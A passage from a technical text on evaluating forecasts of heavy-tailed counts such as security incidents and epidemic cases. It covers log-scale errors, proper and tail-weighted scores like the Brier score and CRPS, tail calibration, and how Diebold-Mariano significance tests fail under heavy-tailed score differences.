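A forecaster of mostly-zero counts escapes this trap if the score is the mean squared error of logarithms, with 1 added so that zeros have a logarithm:

$$\text{MSLE}=\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\big[\ln(1+y_t)-\ln(1+f_t)\big]^2.$$

For large counts, squared logarithmic error depends only on the ratio of outcome to forecast, so forecasting 100 when the count is 1,000 gives about the same error as forecasting 1,000 when it is 10,000. The best forecast under this measure is the geometric mean of $1+Y$, minus 1. It is below the ordinary mean whenever the count is uncertain, and it is usually above the median when counts are right-skewed.

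The logarithm also removes the problem of infinite variance. If $P(Y>y)\approx Cy^{-\alpha}$, then

$$P(\ln Y>z)=P(Y>e^z)\approx Ce^{-\alpha z},$$

which falls off exponentially. Squared log errors therefore have a finite mean and variance for any positive tail index, even 0.5, provided the forecasts do not themselves run to extremes. But a finite variance does not stop one week from dominating. If A's and B's misses in the ordinary weeks were all too high, their scores for the year are 0.295 and 0.345. A ranks first, yet the burst week still accounts for 97% of A's total.

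Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023) argue in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* that errors on the log scale are errors in the growth rate. If cases start at $y_0$ and grow at rate $r$ for $t$ weeks, they reach $y_0e^{rt}$, and a forecast based on the rate $\hat r$ has an absolute log error of $t|\hat r-r|$. In raw counts, underestimating the growth rate gives a smaller error than overestimating it by the same amount. If the rate is off by 0.25 a week for two weeks, the error from underestimating is 61% as large as the error from overestimating.

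A second argument for scoring forecasts on the logarithms of counts is that it keeps the places with the largest counts from dominating the average score. When the standard deviation of a count is proportional to its mean, as it nearly is for large counts under a negative binomial distribution, even a perfect forecaster has larger errors where counts are larger. After taking logarithms, that forecaster's expected score is nearly the same whatever the size of the count.

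Bosse and colleagues tested this on seven models that had forecast COVID-19 cases and deaths in 32 European locations in 2021 and 2022. Each model forecast a probability distribution, which they scored with an approximation of the continuous ranked probability score, an extension of absolute error to distributions. For a single forecast, the models usually ranked in much the same order on raw counts as on the log scale. When scores were averaged over many weeks and countries, the rankings differed considerably between the two scales, although the ensemble that combined the models stayed first. Overshooting after a peak worsened the models' scores most on raw counts. It had less effect on the log scale, where missing the start of an upswing had more.

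Before scoring, the researchers removed about 13% of the observations as data anomalies. They also dropped a few erroneous forecasts, under 0.2% of each model's total, because these influenced the averages too much. They dropped these forecasts to illustrate the effect of the scale, and they advise against doing so in a regular evaluation. Removing apparent anomalies from the observations would be even riskier in security data, since a real burst can look exactly like a recording error.

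The 1 added to each count before taking the log is also a choice. With an offset of 0.001, the smallest countries received the largest weight, and with an offset of ten times the median count, the weights were close to those for raw counts. The choice matters most for counts that are often zero. The log distance between no events and one event is 0.69 with an offset of 1, but 6.9 with an offset of 0.001, which is as large as the distance between 0 and 1,000 events with an offset of 1. Forecasters of conflict deaths, who also use log errors, face this choice in nearly every country.

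Taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before scoring keeps a proper scoring rule proper, but taking the logarithm of the resulting score does not. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, logging the score rewarded forecasters for overstating their confidence.

### Stability at the expense of bursts

All these measures make rankings steadier by giving less weight to bursts, but burst weeks may be the only ones a defender cares about. The table uses the 52-week example to show how much weight each measure still gives the burst. The third column assumes that B forecast the burst of 1,000 exactly but still missed by 10 in every other week. The last column gives the number of ordinary weeks A needs to make up for B's lead in the burst week under the original forecasts, 20 from A and 40 from B. Every miss in an ordinary week is an overestimate.

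| Score | A | B | B with the burst forecast exactly | Ordinary weeks to offset the burst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 18,473 | 17,821 | 98 | 405 |
| Squared log error | 0.295 | 0.345 | 0.149 | 33 |
| 0.9 quantile score | 17.2 | 17.6 | 1.0 | 23 |
| MAE | 20.8 | 28.3 | 9.8 | 3 |
| WAPE | 53.6% | 72.8% | 25.2% | 3 |
| Symmetric MAPE | 13.0% | 42.8% | 39.2% | 1 |
| MAPE | 11.7% | 50.9% | 49.0% | 1 |

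The objection is decisive for the two percentage measures, because a forecaster who predicted the burst exactly would still lose badly to one who missed it. The other five measures would all favor the forecaster who predicted the burst, so they do take bursts into account. They mainly fail to reward a slightly smaller error on a burst that nobody foresaw.

A better-designed score cannot avoid the choice between stability and attention to size. Gneiting restates a result by Savage from 1971 that, under mild conditions, every score consistent for the mean has the form

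$$S(f,y)=\phi(y)-\phi(f)-\phi'(f)(y-f)$$

for some convex function $\phi$. Squared error is the case $\phi(y)=y^2$. For two forecasts $a<b$, the term $\phi(y)$ cancels and

$$S(a,y)-S(b,y)=[\phi'(b)-\phi'(a)]\,y+\text{terms without }y.$$

Under any strictly consistent score for the mean, the higher forecast's margin grows in proportion to the burst. Under the corresponding scores for the median, the margin does not depend on the count $y$ once $y$ is above both forecasts. A ranking unaffected by burst size therefore requires scoring forecasts of something other than the mean.

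Losses that combine squared and absolute error tend to reward forecasts of a quantity that nobody wanted. The Huber loss, one of the alternatives that Chen and colleagues used to fit models to Wikipedia page views, squares errors up to a threshold and grows linearly beyond it. With a threshold of 10, the best forecast for the belief of 10, 20 or 500 is 17.5, which is neither the mean nor the median and changes with the threshold.

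The best reply to the objection is to choose the score that fits the decision. Suppose a team must set its capacity for next week, each incident beyond capacity costs $u$, and each unused place costs $o$. By the same argument as before, the cheapest capacity is the quantile at level $u/(u+o)$. With the belief of 10, 20 or 500, the team should prepare for 500 if an unhandled incident costs more than four times as much as an unused place. If it costs between two thirds and four times as much, preparing for 20 is cheaper, and a score that appears to ignore the burst is the right one. A yearly budget calls for the mean, and therefore for squared error or another score that rewards forecasting the mean. MAPE would be right only if a miss of a given size did less harm as the count grew, which is hard to imagine for incidents or attacks.

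Epidemiologists disagree about which decision should take priority. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that places with many cases deserve the most weight because they matter most for public health. But they note that officials may care especially about numbers that start to rise from a low level. They suggest asking officials about their priorities, or combining scores on several scales with explicit weights.

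Forecasters need to know in advance how they will be judged. Gneiting argues that organizers should either announce the score or name the feature they want, and Kolassa adds that it usually makes no sense to judge one set of point forecasts by several measures. Cerqueira et al. (2025), however, note in *ModelRadar* that most measures agree on the best model when the sample is large enough. That can be true when one model is better all round, but not when forecasters report different features of a skewed distribution. In Gneiting's simulation, squared and absolute error still disagreed even with 100,000 forecasts.

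If a decision depends only on extreme weeks, even a well-chosen point forecast is of limited use. For such decisions, *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) recommends scoring the whole forecast distribution, with extra weight on the tail.

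## Scores for the tail, and why judging only the extreme cases misleads

Scoring point forecasts only in weeks with a burst is simpler than scoring whole distributions, but a forecaster can do well on it by always predicting a burst. In the 52-week example, someone who forecast 1,000 incidents every week would have a perfect score, even though the MSE of those forecasts over the full year is about 942,000, more than 50 times that of A or B.

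### The forecaster's dilemma

Lerch and colleagues showed that judging only the extreme cases misleads even when no forecast is that absurd. They simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part $\mu$ and random noise. Both parts were normally distributed with mean zero. The predictable part had a variance of 1/3 and the noise had a variance of 2/3, so the outcomes had a variance of 1 and no heavy tail.

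The "perfect" forecaster reported $\mu$. The "unconditional" forecaster had only the long-run mean, so it always reported 0. The "extremist" deliberately reported $\mu + 2.5$.

| Forecaster | MSE, all outcomes | MSE, largest 5% | MAE, all outcomes | MAE, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.67 | 2.12 | 0.64 | 1.35 |
| Unconditional | 0.99 | 4.30 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 | 2.51 | 1.16 |

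The extremist's MSE over all outcomes is about ten times the perfect forecaster's, but the extremist ranks first when only the largest 5% of outcomes are scored. If people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, always predicting one becomes a good strategy. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma.

This happens because large outcomes are mostly large by chance. Among cases with an outcome of $y$, the predictable part averages only $y/3$. When the outcome is 2, the perfect forecast therefore averages 0.67, which is 1.33 too low, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is 1.17 too high. The extremist has the lower expected squared error whenever the outcome exceeds 1.875.

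Selecting cases by the forecast avoids this effect. Outcomes average 1 when the perfect forecaster predicts 1, but −1.5 when the extremist does, so the bias is visible. A security team can therefore safely judge a forecaster on the weeks with the highest forecasts. To compare two forecasters on the same weeks, it can use the weeks when either forecast a high count, because it could have picked them before seeing the counts.

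The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict, as bursts of attacks usually are. When the simulation had much less noise, the perfect forecaster came first on the extreme outcomes too.

Lerch and colleagues found the same distortion in real forecasts of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. They scored four models with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends absolute error to distributions. Over all quarters, each model did better for the current quarter than for four quarters ahead, as expected. In roughly the tenth of quarters with the highest inflation, all four seemed to do better four quarters ahead. The simplest model scored 0.157 four quarters ahead and 0.214 for the current quarter.

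As that example shows, switching from point forecasts to distributions does not help if the evaluation still drops the ordinary cases. Dropping them ranks forecasters the same way as multiplying each score by 1 when a burst happens and by 0 otherwise. Gneiting's result on weighted scores implies that the best forecast is then the distribution of counts given that a burst happens. For example, if only 500 events would be a burst, a forecaster who thinks the count will be 10, 20 or 500 scores best by forecasting 500 with certainty, even if she gives it a probability of only 0.2.

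### The probability of passing a threshold

The sound alternatives keep every week in the evaluation and change what the forecaster reports or how the score weights it. The simplest is to ask for the probability $p$ that the count will exceed a threshold $r$. The Brier score is the squared error of that probability,

$$\text{BS}=(p-\mathbf 1\{y>r\})^2,$$

where $\mathbf 1\{y>r\}$ is 1 if the count $y$ exceeds the threshold and 0 otherwise. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

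$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=q(1-q)+(p-q)^2,$$

which is lowest at $p=q$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting what they believe.

The 52-week example now has a threshold of 100 incidents and four new forecasters. Three of them each give a constant probability. The fourth bases its probability on warnings about new exploits, which came in five of the 52 weeks, including the week of the burst.

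| Forecast probability of more than 100 incidents | Brier score, burst week only | Brier score, all 52 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 90% every week | 0.01 | 0.795 |
| 2% every week | 0.96 | 0.0189 |
| 0.01% every week | 1.00 | 0.0192 |
| 30% after a warning, 0.5% otherwise | 0.49 | 0.0164 |

The forecaster who always says 90% scores best on the burst week alone. Over the full year, that forecaster scores worst by a wide margin, and the one who used the warnings scores best despite four false alarms.

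The forecasters who said 2% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score, although the first considered a burst 200 times as likely. If 2% is right, their expected scores differ by only about 0.0004 a week. If the year had contained no burst, the 0.01% forecaster would have scored better. The size of a burst doesn't affect the Brier score, but the score is poor at distinguishing one small probability from another.

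Rare exceedances can sometimes be predicted well. In four collections of online data, Miotto and Altmann found that as a threshold rose, it became easier to use simple information to tell which items would pass it. For papers in the journal *PLOS ONE*, they used views in the first two months to predict which 1% would have at least 7,500 views after two years. Their predictions scored 93% on a scale where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect separation. But those early views are part of the final total, whereas a weekly incident count starts again from zero.

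### Scoring a quantile

A team that plans its capacity may prefer a quantile of the count to a probability. For a forecast $f$ of the quantile at level $\tau$, the quantile score is

$$\text{QS}_\tau(f,y)=\begin{cases}\tau\,(y-f) & \text{if } y>f,\\ (1-\tau)\,(f-y) & \text{if } y\le f.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the four forecasters in the table expect exactly 1,000 incidents if there is a burst and 20 otherwise. At the 0.9 level, the 2% and 0.01% forecasters both report 20 every week, so they tie with an average score of 17.0. The forecaster who used the warnings reports 1,000 in five weeks and scores 7.5.

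At the 0.99 level, the 2% forecaster reports 1,000 every week and scores 9.6, against 18.7 for the 0.01% forecaster. But the forecaster who always says 90% also reports 1,000 every week, and so also scores 9.6. A quantile score depends on the forecast distribution at only one level, so forecasters who differ greatly elsewhere can get the same score.

### The CRPS and its weighted form

The CRPS avoids choosing a single threshold by adding up the Brier scores at all of them. For counts,

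$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\sum_{z=0}^{\infty}\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2,$$

where $F(z)$ is the forecast probability of a count of at most $z$. For continuous quantities, an integral replaces the sum. If the forecast puts all its probability on one number, the CRPS equals the absolute error.

In the example, each forecaster's probability is the same at all 980 thresholds from 20 to 999, so the CRPS is 980 times the Brier score and ranks the forecasters identically. The rankings can differ when forecasters disagree about the size of a burst. Suppose two forecasters both give a burst a 30% probability, but one expects 500 incidents and the other 1,000. If 1,000 arrive, the first has a CRPS of 735 and the second 480, although their Brier scores at the threshold of 100 are equal.

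An equivalent formula shows how the CRPS responds to very large bursts. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution,

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|.$$

Once the count is higher than anything either forecaster considered possible, each further event adds 1 to both scores, so the difference between them stops growing.

To emphasize bursts, one can give each threshold a weight $w(z)$. The threshold-weighted CRPS is

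$$\text{twCRPS}(F,y)=\sum_{z=0}^{\infty}w(z)\big(F(z)-\mathbf 1\{y\le z\}\big)^2,$$

for example with $w(z)=1$ for thresholds of 100 or more and 0 below. The weight depends on the threshold and not on the outcome, so quiet weeks still count. The forecaster who always says 90% adds 729 to the total in every week without a burst. This is why the weighted score stays proper while the burst-only average does not.

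Lerch and colleagues applied this score to their simulated outcomes, with all the weight above 1.64. The perfect forecaster again came first, with 0.018, while the unconditional forecaster scored 0.019 and the extremist 0.575. The extremist had come first, with 0.79 against the perfect forecaster's 0.96, when the CRPS was averaged only over outcomes above 1.64.

Two forecasts that agree above the threshold and differ below it get the same weighted score. Lerch and colleagues suggest a weight that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around the threshold, so the rest of the distribution still has some influence on the score.

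A threshold that no count in the test period reaches causes a worse problem. The score is then the sum of $(1-F(z))^2$ above the threshold, which depends only on the forecast. The forecaster who gives extreme counts the lower probability wins, even if the heavier tail is correct, so a very high threshold brings back the bias towards forecasters who rule out bursts.

### When the mean is infinite

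The expected CRPS, too, is finite only if the count has a finite mean. At a threshold that the count passes with probability $q$, even a forecaster who reports exactly $q$ has an expected Brier score of $q(1-q)$, which is close to $q$ when $q$ is small. The CRPS sums these Brier scores over all thresholds, and the probabilities of passing the thresholds add up to the mean. If the tail index is 1 or less, the mean is infinite, so the expected CRPS is infinite too. Putting the weight on high thresholds does not make it finite.

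The hourly honeypot counts are well clear of this limit, but financial losses and counts of leaked records often are not. Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem in *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* when they compared forecasts of losses in the Advisen database. They replaced each loss $y$ with $\Phi^{-1}(F(y))$, the standard normal value at the same percentile as $y$ in the forecast distribution $F$, and computed the CRPS of a standard normal forecast for that value. This score has a finite expectation whenever the original forecast is correct.

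But this residual CRPS is no longer proper. A correct forecast has an expected score of 0.56, while a forecast so wide that every loss falls near its median scores about 0.23. A forecast that is far too narrow can score well above 0.56, so neither a low nor a high score identifies the correct forecast. Malavasi and colleagues found that loss forecasts based on common classifications of cyber incidents were often statistically indistinguishable from forecasts based on a random classification. A tie on this score is weak evidence that two forecasts are equally good.

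### Tail scores that favour wide forecasts

A small change in how a tail score sets its limits can also make the score improper. In *DeepLévy*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested a neural network for heavy-tailed forecasting on Bitcoin returns, daily COVID-19 cases and simulated data. Their tail measure adds up the CRPS only below the forecast's own 10th percentile and above its 90th, so forecasters can move the limits by changing the forecast.

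Suppose a count, treated as continuous, is equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200, and lower tail scores are better. If each forecast's own 10th and 90th percentiles set the limits of the tails, the correct forecast has an expected score of 0.93. A forecast spread evenly from 50 to 250 has limits of 70 and 230, and its expected score is only 0.13 because no outcome falls outside them. If the limits are fixed at 110 and 190 for both forecasts, the correct one still scores 0.93, but the wide one scores 4.03.

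Yang and colleagues acknowledge that widening a forecast can lower the penalty and that fixed thresholds would be stricter. They defend the measure by arguing that the same rule applies to all models. However, a rule that favours wide forecasts can still favour one model over another.

Yang and colleagues' model came first on this measure, with 0.461 against 0.479 for the best competing design, but it was behind on the ordinary CRPS, with 0.293 against 0.266. Only 97.6% of outcomes fell below its 99.5% quantile, which suggests that its forecasts were too narrow and that it did not win by making them too wide. But for the two real datasets, the test segments were selected for their heavy tails. That selection adds extreme outcomes, so even a correct forecast could have fallen short of 99.5%, and the coverage figure cannot settle whether the forecasts were too wide.

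### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the forecaster gave to the count that occurred:

$$\text{LogS}(F,y)=-\ln f(y),$$

where $f(y)$ is the forecast probability of exactly $y$ events or, for a continuous quantity, the forecast density at $y$. It separates small probabilities much better than the Brier score does. In the example, the forecaster who used the warnings averages 0.055, the 2% forecaster 0.095 and the 0.01% forecaster 0.177. Someone who had called a burst impossible would have an infinite score, whatever happened in the other 51 weeks.

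Two proper scores focus on the tail. One is the censored likelihood score. When the count $y$ exceeds the threshold, this score is $-\ln f(y)$, where $f(y)$ is the forecast probability of $y$. Otherwise, it is minus the logarithm of the forecast probability that the count would not exceed the threshold, so it ignores how the forecaster divided that probability among ordinary counts.

The conditional likelihood score is zero in ordinary weeks. In a burst week it is

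$$-\ln\frac{f(y)}{P_F(Y>r)},$$

where $P_F(Y>r)$ is the forecast probability of a burst. This does judge burst weeks alone, but it escapes the forecaster's dilemma because it first asks what each forecaster expected if a burst came. The price is that it says nothing about how likely the forecaster thought a burst was. On the simulated outcomes of Lerch and colleagues, both versions ranked the perfect forecaster first and the extremist last.

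Because the logarithm is sensitive to small probabilities, one observation can also account for most of a difference in scores. Ataei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Two Faces of Financial Chaos*, forecast a monthly index of how widely the returns of large US stocks differ from one another. Their test period was the 252 months from January 2005 to December 2025. The table compares a model with normally distributed errors, a similar one with heavy-tailed Student-t errors, and one whose errors include sudden upward bursts.

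| Error distribution | MSE | Average log score, 252 months | Log score, March 2020 | Average log score without March 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.101 | 0.320 | 26.6 | 0.215 |
| Student-t | 0.101 | 0.253 | 10.0 | 0.214 |
| With bursts | 0.101 | 0.231 | 8.7 | 0.197 |

Over the whole period, the burst model's total log score was 22.4 points better than the normal model's, and 17.8 of those points came from March 2020, when the pandemic hit the markets. Without that month, the normal and Student-t models are practically tied. All three models are tied on MSE even with March 2020 included, because their point forecasts are about equally good.

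That month deserves more weight here than a burst usually does in an MSE ranking, where a slightly higher forecast can be enough to win. The 17.8-point gap means that the density at the observed value was about 50 million times as high under the burst model as under the normal model, which is strong evidence against normal errors. The gap does not show that the burst model is better in ordinary months, and it hardly helps to choose between the two models that allowed for extremes, which were only 1.3 points apart in March 2020.

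Ataei and colleagues also scored forecasts of the probability of a surge, an unusually large monthly rise in the index. There were 21 surges. The best of their 18 models had a Brier score of 0.071, compared with 0.076 for always forecasting the observed frequency of surges. No single month can dominate that comparison, but the differences between models are very small.

### Differences that expected scores cannot show

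None of these scores can reliably identify the shape of the tail beyond the data. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019) proved in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* that no score is strictly consistent for the tail index, so one cannot ask forecasters for that number and reward only the right answer.

A mixture can draw each outcome from a distribution with a tail index of 1.5 with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise from one with an index of 3. However small a positive $\lambda$ is, the heavier tail eventually dominates, so the mixture has an index of 1.5. If a score always rewarded the correct index, a report of 3 would have the better expected score at $\lambda=0$, and a report of 1.5 would at $\lambda=1$. But the difference between their expected scores changes linearly with $\lambda$, so for small enough positive $\lambda$ the report of 3 would still have the better expected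 score, although 1.5 is the correct index. This is a contradiction, so no score can always reward the correct index.

Their second result covers forecasts of whole distributions. Let $G$ be the true distribution, $F$ one with a heavier tail, and $F_\lambda=\lambda F+(1-\lambda)G$ their mixture. Write $\bar S(F,G)$ for the expected score of forecast $F$ when outcomes follow $G$. For every proper score with finite expectations,

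$$\bar S(F_\lambda,G)-\bar S(G,G)\le\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\big[\bar S(G,F)-\bar S(F,F)\big].$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $\lambda$ does, but the tail of $F_\lambda$ stays as heavy as that of $F$. A forecast with the wrong tail index can therefore have an expected score arbitrarily close to the best possible.

Suppose the true distribution and the one mixed into it are power laws that start at 10, with tail indices of 3 and 1.5, and the second has a weight $\lambda$ of one in a thousand. The true distribution has a finite variance, but the mixture's is infinite. The correct forecast has an expected CRPS of 3, and the mixture's is higher by about 0.0000013. The mixture doubles the probability of a count above 1,000, from one in a million to two in a million. It overstates the probability of a count above 100,000 a thousandfold, but no security record is long enough to show the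 error.

*Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts* (Allen, Koh and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to sets of scores, so using several scores together does not avoid the limit. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) acknowledges that the same limit applies to its own comparisons, and that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

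The result matters less to a security team than it may seem. As Brehmer and Strokorb point out, the tail index is usually a means of extrapolating to something else, such as a high quantile, and quantiles can be scored. But it is a mistake to take a good average score as support for the probabilities a forecast gives to counts far larger than any in the test period.

### Tail calibration

Scores rank forecasters, but they do not show what is wrong with a forecast. Allen and colleagues propose a separate check on whether its probabilities for extreme outcomes are reliable. They split the probability of a very large count into two factors,

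$$P(Y>t+x)=P(Y>t)\;P(Y>t+x\mid Y>t),$$

which are how often the count passes a high threshold $t$ and how far it goes beyond it.

To check the first factor, one divides the number of exceedances by the number that the forecasts implied:

$$\text{occurrence ratio}=\frac{\text{number of periods with } y_i>t}{\sum_i\big(1-F_i(t)\big)}.$$

A ratio above 1 means the forecasts gave exceedances too little probability. In the 52-week example with a threshold of 100, the ratio is 0.96 for the forecaster who always said 2%, 0.02 for the one who said 90% and 192 for the one who said 0.01%. The forecaster who used the warnings has a ratio of 0.58, but one burst is far too little evidence to show that those probabilities were too high.

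For the second factor, one computes for every exceedance

$$z_i=\frac{F_i(y_i)-F_i(t)}{1-F_i(t)}.$$

For each count above $t$, the analyst computes the forecast probability of a count no larger than the observed one, given that the count exceeds $t$. If the forecasts describe the size of bursts correctly, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many values near 1 mean that bursts were larger than forecast. Because the cumulative distribution of a count rises in steps, the analyst picks a random point within the step at the observed count.

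Both checks are necessary. A forecaster who halves every probability above the threshold keeps the right distribution of sizes and fails only the first check. Another forecaster might know how often calm and turbulent weeks occur but not which kind is coming, and confidently predict one or the other at random. This forecaster passes the first check because the exceedance probabilities are right on average, but fails the second because large bursts mostly arrive in turbulent weeks, when the forecast was often for a calm one.

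Calibration over the whole distribution does not guarantee calibration in the tail, and a forecast that is calibrated in the tail can still be uninformative. In a simulation with a million cases, Allen and colleagues included a forecaster that ignored information about the current case and always issued the long-run distribution. It passed the check for tail calibration as well as a forecaster that used the information. The difference appeared only when they divided the cases into three groups by that information and repeated the check in each. The check therefore works best alongside a proper score, which rewards the use of information.

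Tail calibration is defined for ever higher thresholds, but a real record has few observations above a very high threshold, so the choice of threshold is a compromise. Zhan and colleagues had 130 extreme hours in one period of the honeypot data, which would be enough for a histogram of the $z_i$ with ten bars of about 13 hours each. Chance alone would typically move each bar up or down by three or four hours if the hours were independent, and the real uncertainty is greater because extreme hours come in runs.

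## Simulations of significance tests on heavy-tailed scores

Whichever score an evaluator uses, one forecaster will have the lower average over the test period, and the gap may be luck. The usual check is a test that Diebold and Mariano proposed in 1995. It starts from the score differences $d_1,\dots,d_n$, one forecaster's score minus the other's in each period. The null hypothesis is that their expected value is zero, so that neither forecaster is better. The test statistic is

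$$\text{DM}=\frac{\bar d}{\hat\sigma/\sqrt n},$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference and $\hat\sigma^2$ estimates the variance of the differences plus twice their covariances across nearby periods. The covariances matter because a forecaster who is ahead this week is often ahead next week too. If DM is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level and calls the difference significant.

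Those limits come from the normal distribution. By the central limit theorem, DM is close to normal in a long enough record if distant periods are nearly independent and the differences have a finite variance (strictly, a finite moment of order slightly above two). The test should then reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time, 2.5% in each direction.

In the 52-week example, A's squared error minus B's is −96 in each ordinary week and 38,800 in the burst week. The average difference is 652 in B's favour and its standard error is 748, so DM is only 0.87 and B's lower MSE is far from significant. The same happens with any single burst whose difference is much larger than all the others, because that difference makes up nearly all of both the average and the standard error, and their ratio is then about 1. With $k$ bursts of similar size that all favour the same forecaster, DM is about $\sqrt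 k$, so it takes four of them to pass 1.96.

The test is more misleading in years without bursts. If bursts come once in 405 weeks on average, the rate at which A and B have the same expected squared error, 88% of years contain no burst. In those years A's squared error is 96 lower than B's every week, the standard error is practically zero, and the test overwhelmingly favours A. Even with ten years of data, this happens 28% of the time, although the null hypothesis is true and every variance is finite.

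### Differences with infinite variance

Frederiksen and colleagues studied what happens when the variance is not finite. They simulated the score differences directly, without any counts or forecasts behind them. Each difference was half the previous one plus random noise,

$$d_t=0.5\,d_{t-1}+Z_t.$$

The noise had a tail index between 1.1 and 1.9 and a mean of zero, so the null hypothesis was true. In one version, extreme values were positive as often as negative. In the other, 90% of them were positive, as if the first forecaster had nearly all of the very bad periods. The simulations generated 10,000 records for each combination of tail index and record length, with lengths from 1,000 to 100,000 periods, and counted how often a 5% test rejected the null hypothesis.

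The Diebold-Mariano test performed well with symmetric tails, rejecting between 3.0% and 7.6% of the time. The table gives the percentage of false rejections with skewed tails for the standard test and for a remedy called subsampling.

| Tail index | Standard test, 1,000 periods | Standard test, 100,000 periods | Subsampling, 1,000 periods | Subsampling, 10,000 periods | Subsampling, 100,000 periods |
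|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2 | 70.6 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 15.1 |
| 1.3 | 35.2 | 33.0 | 15.3 | 8.1 | 6.0 |
| 1.5 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 8.3 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| 1.7 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 6.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| 1.9 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 |

At the lower tail indices, a hundred times more data hardly helps the standard test. A few of the largest differences govern both the average and its standard error, and the two keep pace with each other as the record grows. DM therefore settles into a fixed distribution, but not a normal one. Frederiksen and colleagues derive its mean. For independent periods with tail index $\alpha$, and with a share $p$ of the extremes on the positive side, the mean is

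$$(2p-1)\,\frac{\Gamma\!\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right)}{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\!\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With symmetric tails this is zero. With 90% of the extremes on one side it is about −4.7 at a tail index of 1.1, −1.3 at 1.3 and −0.6 at 1.5, so at 1.1 the typical statistic is already far beyond −1.96.

The mean is negative for the same reason that A does better in calm years. If two forecasters are equally good but one makes nearly all the very large errors, that forecaster must be slightly ahead in most other periods. Most records contain no error large enough to cancel that lead. When a record does contain one, the standard error also grows, so the statistic stays moderate. False rejections therefore mostly favour the forecaster that makes the rare, very large errors.

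Tail indices this low occur in real comparisons. In *Forecast Comparison Tests Under Fat-Tails*, Yamashita (2021) estimated mostly values below 2 for score differences between forecasts of financial volatility. Yamashita also found that the distortion grows as the tails get thicker and more lopsided.

For security counts, the risk depends on the forecasts as well as the data. With moderate forecasts, squared-error differences have a finite variance for the hourly honeypot attacks, but not for weekly totals of the hours spent on incidents, because the tail index of those totals is only about 1.5. A forecaster who repeats the last count halves the index. This lowers the smaller of the honeypot's indices from 2.8 to 1.4, so the variance is no longer finite.

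Score differences are also likely to be skewed in security data, because bursts only increase counts. If one forecaster's predictions are always higher, every burst favours it and all the extreme differences have the same sign. If one forecaster repeats the last count, all the largest differences count against it. The symmetric case requires each forecaster to predict the higher count some of the time.

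Absolute error and the quantile score are safer because the difference between two forecasters' scores in any period cannot exceed the gap between their forecasts. The variance of that difference is therefore infinite only if at least one of the forecasts has infinite variance.

### Subsampling

The remedy that Frederiksen and colleagues recommend takes its limits from the data instead of the normal distribution. It uses a simpler statistic with no estimate of covariances,

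$$T_n=\frac{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^n d_t^2}}.$$

The evaluator first computes $T_n$ over the whole record, then chooses a window length. The simulations used $1.5\sqrt n$, rounded down, which is 47 for 1,000 periods. The evaluator slides the window along the record one period at a time and computes the same statistic inside each of the 954 windows. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of these values replace −1.96 and 1.96 as critical values, and the test rejects if $T_n$ falls outside them.

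This works because, when the null hypothesis is true, the statistic has nearly the same distribution in a long window as in the full record, whatever the tail index. The window values therefore show the spread and skew of $T_n$. When one forecaster is better, $T_n$ grows faster with the length of the record than the window values do, and eventually exceeds them.

A window of 47 periods, though, is too short to represent a record of 1,000 well when the tails are very heavy. At a tail index of 1.1, subsampling still rejects a true null hypothesis half the time with 1,000 periods and 15% of the time with 100,000. A record of 100,000 periods spans about 11 years of hourly data, but more than 1,900 years of weekly data. At tail indices of 1.5 and above, the false rejection rate is tolerable at every simulated length. The malware reports that Bakdash and colleagues studied cover only 366 weeks,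 well below the shortest simulated record.

In simulations with finite variance, where the correction was unnecessary, the two tests detected real differences about equally often. With the heaviest tails in these simulations, the standard test did better when the tails were symmetric, and subsampling did better when they were skewed. If the tail index of the differences is below 1, their mean does not exist, and neither test can establish that one forecaster is better on average. This would be the case for forecasts of the weekly hours that jump after each burst, with an index of about 0.75.

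Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to ten methods for forecasting the 5% quantile of daily changes in the Korean won's exchange rate against the dollar. They fitted the models to data from the 1990s and scored them by the quantile score on 6,333 days from January 2000 to December 2025. One method was a version of GARCH, a model that estimates the likely size of the next price swing from recent ones. By the standard test, it was significantly better than all nine others. With subsampling, it was no longer significantly better than the three simplest methods, which use the quantile of the changes over the last 125, 250 or 500 days. Against the 500-day method, $T_n$ was 5.23, below the upper limit of 6.29 from the windows.

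The differences between those two methods had a tail index of about 1.5, and 86% of the largest 1% counted against the simple method. Frederiksen and colleagues offer this as a plausible explanation for the changed result, but it does not fit perfectly. False rejections caused by skewed tails should mostly favour the method with rare, very large errors, which here is the simple method, yet the standard test went against it. An upper limit of 6.29 means that GARCH was far ahead in some of the 119-day windows. Long runs in which the same method does better may therefore explain the changed result just as well as heavy tails do, especially since the standard test allowed for dependence over only 20 days.

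### Too few exceedances

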